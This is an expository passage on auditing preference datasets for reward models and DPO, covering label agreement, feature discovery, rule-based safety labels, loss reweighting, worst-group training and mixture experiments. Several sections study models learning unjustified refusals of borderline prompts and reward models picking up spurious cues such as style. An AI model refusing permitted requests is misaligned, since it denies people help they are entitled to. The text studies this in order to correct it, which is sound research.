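In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use a classifier to label whole datasets by the human value each conversation involves. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for papers on human values, assigned each paper a value, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned each of 6,501 HH-RLHF conversations to one category. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the hand labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The table shows the two largest categories and the smallest.

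| Value | HH-RLHF, by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Justice and rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues concluded that all three datasets lean towards useful information and neglect civic values such as justice. Their finding describes what the conversations are about. For example, a user's question about buying a slave counts under justice even though the assistant only replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The chosen and rejected responses have almost identical shares of each value, so the method can't show which values the annotators rewarded.

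The classifier's design may be partly responsible. It processed at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each conversation, and the two versions of a conversation in HH-RLHF are identical until the last reply. In long conversations, the classifier probably never reached the part that differs.

The small shares are also unreliable. For HH-RLHF, the classifier found little more than half as much justice as the hand labels did. In the WebGPT data, a share of 0.04% is about eight of the 19,578 texts, so about eight mistakes could double it or reduce it to zero. Obi and colleagues checked 500 of the classifier's labels by hand and found that 84% were right, which is accurate enough to rank the large categories but not to measure the tiny ones.

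### Count the pairs

An auditor who reads a random sample can easily miss a small cell. If a cell holds a share $p$ of the data, a sample of $n$ pairs misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the sample has to contain

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

pairs. One example proves only that the cell isn't empty, so the table also gives the sample needed to find ten.

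| Cell's share of the data | Chance that 500 pairs miss it | Pairs for a 95% chance of finding one | Pairs for a 95% chance of finding ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 299 | about 1,570 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 598 | about 3,140 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2,995 | about 15,700 |

These odds are for a single cell. If a grid has 20 cells that each hold 0.5% of the data, a sample of 598 has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of them.

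Judging what a cell teaches takes more pairs. If a response with some feature, such as a refusal, wins a share $w$ of the $n$ pairs the auditor has read, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 7 percentage points. With 50 pairs it is 14. A random sample would need about 40,000 pairs to include 200 from a cell that holds 0.5% of the data, so it takes much less work to search for likely members with keywords or a classifier and read those. The auditor still has to read some of the pairs the search didn't flag, or the count will leave out any members the search missed.

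Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than the formula assumes. An HH-RLHF conversation usually supplies about four pairs, so 200 pairs may come from only 50 conversations, and the true margin of error could be as wide as 14 points. Duplicates across sources also inflate counts, as Onuoha and colleagues found with Swahili datasets that reuse one pool of tweets.

The count should cover the pairs that will be used in training. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a small safety dataset from equal numbers of benign, borderline and harmful prompts. After they selected and labelled the pairs, only 73 of the remaining 465 (16%) had prompts from the harmful sources, and only ten pairs were about self-harm.

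### Find what separates chosen from rejected responses

Within each cell, the auditor can start by counting how often the longer response wins, how often a refusal wins, and how often each source model wins. Lyu and Rahmani had one model write candidate responses under three instructions of increasing strictness. In 346 of their 465 pairs, the rejected response was written under the strictest instruction. A model trained on this data could learn to penalise that instruction's style as well as unnecessary refusals.

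In 2024, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, went further by measuring what a reward model had picked up from a dataset. Their method has four steps:

1. List the features the dataset is meant to teach and others it might teach by accident. They listed 19: helpfulness and harmlessness as the intended ones, and 17 more, such as eloquence and positive sentiment.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, mark each feature as present or absent in every chosen and rejected text.
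3. Score all the texts with a reward model trained on the dataset, and with an earlier version that wasn't.
4. Regress the scores on the features.

If $t(\tau)$ is 1 when text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, the regression for pair $i$ is

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau \beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in a pair share, such as the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is then the number of points feature $\tau$ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

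Revel and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF with two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Before training on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered a text's score by 0.85 points. After training, harmlessness raised the score by 2.09 points, and the amount that eloquence added fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure, training on the dataset had roughly the effect its creators intended.

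But even after training on these pairs, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of them. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance". Much of it may be the reward model failing to fit HH-RLHF's noisy labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that it got right both times. Pairs that two independent models both label differently from the human annotator are worth rechecking, though the models could share a bias.

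In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the harmlessness figure of 2.09 depends on at most 27% of the data. So many ties could mean that the responses are very similar, or that a yes-or-no mark is too coarse to distinguish them.

Revel and colleagues also tested whether tone alone could change the reward model's choices. They had another model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewrite made the chosen response less positive, the odds of a correct ranking turning into an incorrect one rose by 13%. This effect is small, but auditors could not have found it by counting prompts and labels.

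### Find features without a list

SEAL can measure only the features on its list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds features without a list. The paper distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label. The method's first step finds the measurable preferences, the second names them, and the third tests which ones the annotators rewarded.

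The first step is to convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a small set of features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset and about four for any one pair, which pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast, such as using emojis.

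In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the contrast. A second model, given only that description, picks the response that fits it better in each of up to 300 new pairs. If its choices don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature.

The third step fits a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

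$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the pair and $\ell$ is the difference in length, included because annotators often favour longer responses. The fit gives an estimate of how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning at a given length.

They ran the method on seven datasets. The table shows some of the results, including those for LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers.

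| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
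| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs behind the first row, they found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests and that the winning response was often unsafe. To check whether this affected training, they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. This is unusually direct evidence that an audit found the pairs that caused a fault.

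The sustainability result shows why an auditor has to read the pairs behind a number. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability was irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even in answers where it matters.

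Checking a dataset's measurable preferences is useful even before anyone labels the data. PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage. Community Alignment's responses, which were generated with negatively correlated sampling, differ more in content, such as whether they are optimistic or critical. A developer who wanted to learn about values could see that PRISM-style sampling wouldn't supply enough contrast, and change the sampling before paying annotators.

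The features account for much of what is predictable about the labels. On average, predictions based on them improved on guessing by 67% as much as a trained reward model's did. In Community Alignment, where some annotators wrote down their reasons, at least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Neither check shows that a feature caused the choice, but the correlation still matters to an audit because a model can learn from it.

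The method can also miss some preferences. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method also averages each feature's effect over the whole dataset, so opposite effects in different cells can cancel out. An auditor could avoid this by running the third step separately for each cell with enough pairs.

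### Preset lists and discovered features

An audit with a preset list of categories finds only what somebody thought to look for. Value Imprint's seven categories, for example, would not have revealed the penalty on sustainability. The list also fixes the level of detail, so a category like "justice" combines questions about slavery with questions about hitting a dog. But an auditor can apply the same list to every dataset, compare the results with a target, and look specifically for something rare but dangerous.

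An audit that derives its categories from the data can find patterns nobody suspected, but it is better at finding common patterns than rare ones. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a contrast that appears in 0.1% of pairs is unlikely to get its own feature. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues highlight appears in 4% of pairs.

Discovery also can't find something that is absent. In the example of 9,800 pairs with ordinary and harmful prompts but no borderline ones, a discovery method would correctly show that refusals win in one group and lose in the other, but not that a third group is missing. An auditor would notice that gap only with a grid written in advance, where the row for borderline prompts would be empty. The two kinds of audit therefore work best together, with a preset grid to find gaps and discovery to find unexpected cues. If discovery turns up a cue that matters,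 the auditor can add it to the grid and count it in later versions of the dataset.

Other ways of discovering features also have limits. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model give reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs, then condense the reasons into a few named dimensions. The model draws on general knowledge of why people choose things, so it can propose a dimension that the labels alone wouldn't reveal. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, 10 to 15 dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options. For language models' responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6%. Some of the remaining variation is surely irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but the low figure is a reason not to assume that a list of discovered features is complete.

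### Measure agreement

To check the labels, the auditor can have two people relabel about 200 pairs per cell without seeing the original choice. Raw agreement can mislead, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. If chance agreement is 50%, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers gives a kappa of only 0.26.

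For safety pairs, kappa can depend heavily on how the auditor records the choices, because this changes the chance agreement $p_e$. Suppose every pair in a cell has one answer and one refusal, and two annotators independently pick the refusal 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of the pairs. If the auditor records the choices as "first response" and "second response" in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, which looks good. Recording them as "refusal" and "answer" instead raises chance agreement to 82% and lowers kappa to zero. The annotators share a general preference for refusing but have no common view of which requests deserve an answer, and that is what the auditor needs to know about a cell of borderline prompts.

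Low agreement can mean that annotators were careless, read the criterion differently or hold different values. Showing the same annotator some pairs twice, with the order swapped, helps identify carelessness, and asking for reasons helps distinguish the other two causes. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators can all make the same mistake.

### Recorded derivations

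Most preference labels come with no record of how the labeller reached them. In October 2026, Lyu and Rahmani published a method for labelling safety pairs that keeps this record. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, gives each prompt a topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it asks for a specific method, and gives each response four attributes, such as whether it is mainly a refusal. Eight written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each response, and the response with the better verdict is labelled as preferred. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

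For example, if a prompt is on a sensitive topic and asks for a specific method, the rules class a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful. Because the attributes, rules and verdicts are recorded, anyone can recompute the label without rerunning the model and trace a bad label to a wrong attribute or a bad rule. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their labels this way. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts.

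A reproducible label can still be wrong, so Lyu and Rahmani had six people label 200 prompts. They then compared Llama's answers with the most common human answer, leaving out ties. The last column uses Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters, and its values aren't directly comparable with those in the previous column.

| Prompt attribute | Llama's accuracy | Kappa, Llama and the majority | Kappa among the six raters |
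|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 78.6% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Learning or research purpose | 78.5% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Historical setting | 96.9% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fictional setting | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Asks for a specific method | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The perfect score for fictional settings comes from only 12 positive cases. The score for topic is probably too low, because 30 of the 40 mismatches involved categories, such as violence, that the raters' form didn't offer.

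The errors on step-by-step instructions are more worrying because they are all false positives. Llama marked 73 prompts as asking for steps, including all 30 that the raters marked. On a sensitive topic, this can make an innocent question look dangerous, so that the rules reward refusing it. The error matters only for prompts that don't also ask for a specific method, since either attribute has the same effect. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how many final labels the errors changed, and the raters didn't check the response attributes or the final labels.

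The accuracy figures also leave out eight prompts for which Llama wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of the labels. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. The failure rate was 4% overall and 36% in that group, so a developer who checked only the overall rate could lose more than a third of the most sensitive cell without noticing.

Written rules make some gaps easy to find. This method never pairs two responses with the same verdict, so no pair can rank a thoughtful refusal above a flat one. Of the 465 pairs, 373 rank helpful compliance above an unjustified refusal, 90 rank a justified refusal above harmful compliance, and the other two rank partial compliance above an unjustified refusal.

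Lyu and Rahmani also had Llama judge the responses directly from short summaries of the same rules. Llama picked one response over the other in 443 pairs, and in 93 of them (21%) its choice was the opposite of the rule-based label. Neither set of labels is known to be right, but in each disputed pair an auditor can trace only the rule-based label to specific attributes.

### Train a model and test each cell

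The final step is to train a model on the data and measure its accuracy in each cell. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this for whole datasets, using three measures that an auditor can also apply to cells. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMArena data and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. These models are small and old now, but the measures are still useful.

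The first measure Shen and colleagues use is the gain from more data. They trained on growing portions of each dataset and tested the results on RewardBench, which has separate sections for chat, reasoning and safety. More data often didn't help and sometimes hurt. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. But HH-RLHF was the best for reasoning, and a single average over the three sections would have hidden this difference. They recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much the full set adds over a random 10% to 25% of it. If a cell's accuracy has stopped rising by that size, more pairs of the same kind are probably redundant.

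The second measure is resistance to noise. Shen and colleagues reversed a random 30% of the labels, and the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. Those percentages overstate the models' resistance, since a model with 65% accuracy would keep 77% of it by guessing. Still, accuracy often falls surprisingly little, and the Bradley-Terry model explains why. If people prefer response A 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are reversed, A still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66 but stays positive, so the reward model still chooses A, but with less confidence.

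Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence of clean labels. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, isn't a reliable sign either. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when the labels got noisier, because the model became less overconfident. Random errors are also less harmful than errors concentrated in one cell. If the 30% of labels that were wrong made up an entire cell, the model would learn the reverse of the right behaviour there, and an average over the dataset might not reveal it.

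The third measure is the embedding similarity of the two responses in a pair. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. When Shen and colleagues trained only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, the smallest model often did better than when trained on a random sample of the same size, but the larger models hardly changed. An auditor can easily use similarity to find pairs with no contrast, but not to judge whether the responses differ in a way that matters. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have nearly the same embedding, yet that pair could be the most informative in its cell.

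To test cells separately, the auditor should hold back whole prompts rather than individual pairs, so that no prompt appears in both training and testing. With 200 test pairs and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points. A held-back set has the same gaps as the data it came from, so the auditor also needs outside prompts, such as XSTest's borderline questions. It is also better to test a trained policy as well as a reward model, because the policy's responses may differ from any in the dataset.

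Training results need a baseline. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on their 465 pairs, and it refused 41% of 1,319 borderline prompts and 85% of 655 toxic ones. They don't give the refusal rates before training, so readers can't tell what the data changed. Their second experiment is more informative because it compares two sets of labels for the same 443 pairs, the rule-based labels and the direct verdicts, with five training runs for each. The model trained on the rule-based labels refused fewer borderline prompts (40.5% against 45.6%) and about as many toxic ones. The difference was consistent across all five runs, but refusal counts don't measure the quality of the extra answers.

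To find out whether a suspicious cell matters, an auditor can train on the full dataset and on a version that replaces the cell's pairs with the same number of others, repeating both runs with several random starts. If the results for that kind of prompt don't change, the cell's pairs were redundant or uninformative, however many there were.

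## Ways to correct an imbalance

Collecting new pairs is the only remedy that adds information to a dataset. The others cost less, but they only change how training uses existing pairs, so they can help when a cell is too small but not when it's empty.

### Collecting new pairs

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 pairs have borderline prompts. To raise their share to 10% without discarding anything, a developer has to collect about 890 more borderline pairs. With the resulting total of roughly 1,090, the margin of error on a win rate near one half falls from 7 percentage points to 3.

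Adding the same number of pairs to a large cell reduces its error much less. In Rolf and colleagues' model of how loss falls as data grows, with an exponent of 0.5, those extra pairs cut the borderline cell's own error term by 57%. Adding them to the 7,300 ordinary pairs instead would cut the ordinary cell's own term by less than 6%.

New pairs are expensive. A later batch also often comes from different annotators or newer models, so a reward model may learn to recognise the batch instead of the distinction the pairs are meant to teach. To prevent this, the developer has to vary the wording and the source, as with contrast pairs.

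### Resampling

Resampling changes how often training uses each pair. Suppose the developer wants to move the shares in the example from 73% ordinary, 25% harmful and 2% borderline to 70%, 20% and 10%. Downsampling keeps all 200 borderline pairs but only 1,400 ordinary and 400 harmful pairs, so it discards 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

Upsampling keeps the total at 10,000 by using each of the 200 borderline pairs five times and leaving out 300 ordinary and 500 harmful pairs. This loses far less data, but developers often run DPO for a single pass to avoid overfitting, and upsampling turns that into five passes over the borderline pairs. The model may learn the right response to those particular prompts without learning what they have in common.

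Resampling makes training steadier. A random batch of 128 pairs from the original data has two or three borderline pairs on average, and about one batch in 13 has none. After upsampling, the average is nearly 13 and almost every batch has some.

### Weighting the loss

Instead of repeating a pair, the developer can multiply its loss by a weight. To give cell $c$ its target share $q_c$ when its actual share is $p_c$, the weight is

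$$w_c=\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The weights $w_c = q_c/p_c$ are called importance weights. The weighted average loss is then $\sum_c p_c w_c\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_c q_c\mathcal{L}_c$, which is the sum the developer wanted to minimise.

| Prompt type | Pairs | Actual share | New share | Weight | Pairs × weight² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,300 | 73% | 70% | 0.96 | 6,712 |
| Harmful | 2,500 | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 1,600 |
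| Borderline | 200 | 2% | 10% | 5.00 | 5,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | | 13,312 |

The cost is a noisier estimate. Suppose the losses $\ell_i$ on individual pairs are independent and have the same variance $s^2$. The variance of their weighted average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=s^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

An ordinary average of $n$ pairs has variance $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally precise average:

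$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{N}{\sum_c q_c^2/p_c}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 13,312, so the effective sample size is about 7,500. The earlier target of 65%, 25% and 10% gives almost the same figure. The effective sample size falls quickly as the weights become more extreme. With target shares of 40%, 10% and 50%, each borderline pair would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be about 780.

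The effective sample size of 7,500 describes the precision of the overall average. The dataset still has only 200 distinct borderline pairs, and weighting can't make them cover situations they don't contain. After weighting, these pairs account for 38% of the variance, so the result depends heavily on which 200 the developer happened to collect. Each mislabelled borderline pair also counts five times as much as before.

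Bai and colleagues tested weighting on HH-RLHF in 2022 by multiplying the harmlessness part of the reward model's loss by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{helpful}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A small model has to give up some of one skill to improve the other, while a large one can fit both kinds of comparison. Once the large model ranks the harmlessness pairs confidently, its loss on them is small, so multiplying that loss by a larger $\lambda$ has little effect. As in the mixture sweep, the developer's exact choice matters less with a larger model, but this may not hold for borderline prompts.

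### Training for the worst-served group

Fixed weights require the developer to decide in advance how much each cell matters. Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes, by minimising the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

In practice, each group starts with a weight $v_g$, and after every step the program multiplies that weight by $e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_g}$ and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change. In the example, a reward model that refuses every prompt with an alarming word has a loss of 0.13 on ordinary and harmful pairs and 2.13 on borderline ones. If the three groups start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 1, one update raises the borderline group's weight from 33% to 79%. Real runs use much smaller values of $\eta$, but the weight moves in the same direction until the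 model stops getting those pairs wrong.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced this procedure for image and text classifiers in 2019. They found that it did little for large networks that had fitted every training example, because training loss was then close to zero for every group, even those that did badly on new examples. It worked much better with stronger regularisation or early stopping. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh, Hu and colleagues adapted the procedure to DPO and improved results for the worst-served groups in data on opinions from different countries.

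Noisy labels are a serious problem for worst-group training. If labellers agree on the better response 90% of the time, the lowest loss a Bradley-Terry model can reach is about 0.33. With 63% agreement, it is 0.66. Worst-group training would keep adding weight to a group with 63% agreement long after the model had learned all it could from that group's labels. A developer can instead compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, but estimating this minimum requires multiple labels for the same comparison.

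Another approach tries to even out a reward model's behaviour without naming any groups. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat reward as a resource to share out among pairs. If $a_i$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores in pair $i$, one version of their fairness measure is

$$F=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

This is the formula for effective sample size, with score gaps in place of weights. Four pairs with gaps of 3, 3, 1 and 1 give 3.2, and four pairs with gaps of 2 give the maximum of 4. The method either adds $F$ to the training objective or multiplies the objective by a power of $F$. Because the log-likelihood is negative, multiplying rewards evenness only if the power is negative.

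On HH-RLHF, a standard reward model gave noticeably different ranges of scores to helpfulness and harmlessness data, and both of Ouyang and colleagues' versions brought the ranges closer together. This is weaker evidence of better balance than it seems, because a difference in average scores between categories may do no harm. Adding 5 points to every response to a prompt, for example, doesn't change which response the best policy prefers. Differences in the gaps between paired responses' scores do affect the policy, but equal gaps aren't always right, because a pair with one dangerous answer should have a larger gap than a pair of nearly identical poems.

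### Separate reward models

Another remedy is to train a separate reward model for each criterion. A single reward model trained on mixed data can be less accurate than models trained on one criterion each, especially if it is small. Meta avoided this problem for Llama 2 in 2023 by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

The separation wasn't complete. About 10% of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, which Meta found especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta then combined the two scores with a rule. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1,

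$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule makes the priorities explicit, and a developer can change the threshold without collecting new labels. But the result depends on the tags. Suppose a borderline prompt gets a useful answer with a safety score of 0.80 and a helpfulness score of 0.90, and a refusal with scores of 0.95 and 0.10. Without a safety tag, the answer ranks far above the refusal. With one, the refusal ranks higher, even though the answer is far above the safety threshold. Separate models keep the criteria apart, but the developer still has to decide which criterion applies to each prompt.

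### Conditional reward models

Running two large reward models during training takes a lot of compute. InternLM2, which Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2024, uses a single reward model and puts a different instruction in front of each kind of data. One instruction might be for judging mathematics and another for judging harmlessness. The score is $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ is the instruction, so the same response can get a high score on one criterion and a low score on another. In the developers' comparison, removing the instructions made the reward model noticeably less accurate on several kinds of data.

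Bai and colleagues suggested that large reward models infer what kind of conversation they are scoring. A conditional model gets this information from an instruction, which should help most where the prompt alone is ambiguous. The drawback is similar to that of Llama 2's safety tags, because someone has to choose the right instruction for every prompt during reinforcement learning.

InternLM2's reward model also uses a loss that keeps easy pairs from dominating training. If the model gives the chosen response a probability $P$ of winning, the loss is

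$$-\big(1-2\max(0,\,P-\tfrac12)\big)^2\log P$$

A pair that the model ranks wrongly keeps its full loss, while one with $P=0.6$ keeps 64% of it and one with $P=0.9$ keeps only 4%. A large cell of easy pairs therefore loses influence sooner than under the ordinary loss, without any need to label which cell each pair belongs to. Wrongly labelled pairs keep their full influence, as they do in worst-group training.

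### Safety as a constraint

In Safe RLHF, which Ji and colleagues used with PKU-SafeRLHF's separate labels, the developer sets a limit $b$ on the policy's average harm:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-b\big)$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the harm model's score for a response, and $\lambda$ is a weight on safety that training adjusts automatically. When the average harm score is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful responses lose more reward, and when it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

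However, the limit applies to an average over the training prompts. Suppose the limit is 0, the model's responses to 95% of prompts have a cost of −1, and its responses to the other 5% have a cost of 10. The average is −0.45, so the model satisfies the constraint even though it gives very harmful answers to 5% of prompts. The constraint removes the need to balance the criteria against each other, but its effect still depends on the mix of prompts. Separate limits for the most dangerous cells would help, if each cell had enough prompts to estimate its cost.

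### Merging separately trained models

Cohere's April 2025 paper on Command A describes training separate expert models on different data, including one for safety and others for areas such as code, mathematics and multilingual text. Cohere then merged the experts by taking weighted averages of their parameters, and polished the merged model with preference training.

With this approach, each team can choose the best mixture for its own expert, and a developer can change an expert's weight in the merge without retraining anything. But averaging two models' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. If the safety expert refuses borderline prompts and the general expert answers them, the merged model could do either, and the developer has to test it to find out which. The final preference training can shift the balance again, so its data still needs to be audited.

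### Testing prompt mixtures for Olmo 3

Developers often settle on a mixture by experiment. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published unusually detailed results from such experiments on the Allen Institute for AI's open language models. They began with 100,000 preference pairs sampled almost uniformly from their pool of prompts, but limited WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to 35% of the mix. They then removed one domain at a time. In three further tests, they combined 50,000 pairs from the original mixture with 50,000 from a single domain.

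The table shows the results after DPO. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test coding, MATH tests mathematics, and AlpacaEval tests chat. The average covers these four benchmarks and five others.

| Training data | Average | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.1 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| Near-uniform mixture | 54.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
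| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 |
| Without mathematics | 54.4 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 67.3 | 35.4 |
| Without miscellaneous data | 48.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 65.3 | 31.2 |
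| Extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 |
| Extra mathematics | 53.3 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 |

Only the mixture without mathematics had a higher average than the near-uniform mixture, and its lead of 0.1 could easily be noise. Removing the mathematics pairs barely changed the MATH score, so most of the large improvement on that test after DPO must have come from pairs in other domains.

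Extra code lowered the HumanEval score by nearly 17 points but raised the LiveCodeBench score by one point, so the model hadn't simply become worse at programming. Extra mathematics and extra chat also didn't raise scores on the tests that best match them. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that a prompt's domain doesn't reliably predict where performance will improve.

The eleven mixtures rank in exactly the same order on HumanEval and AlpacaEval, even though one tests short Python functions and the other tests chat. This suggests a common cause, such as how the model formats its answers or how far each run moved it from the starting point. Removing safety pairs lowered the HumanEval score about as much as adding code did, which would be strange if the test measured only programming. The drop after adding code is therefore good evidence that adding prompts from a domain can lower scores in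 that domain, though it is weak evidence that coding pairs damage coding skill. None of the nine benchmarks tests safety, so the results don't show how removing the safety pairs affected refusals.

Ettinger and colleagues used these results and their own judgement to design nine candidates for the final mixture. Their hand-made mixtures did better than the near-uniform one, though picking the best of nine on the same development tests is likely to produce some advantage from the selection alone. The released data has about 260,000 pairs, of which 28% are chat and instruction-following, 16% coding, 13% science, and 10% each mathematics and safety.

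The amount of data also affected domains differently. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving or fell after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. Enlarging the dataset to improve one skill can therefore weaken another, even if the shares stay the same. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the shares first and then trying different dataset sizes.

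### Why contrast may matter more than the number of prompts

A preference pair is informative about coding only if one response has better code. If both programs work and the chosen response just has a longer explanation, adding 50,000 pairs like it would increase the weight on longer explanations, even though the dataset's records would count them as coding data.

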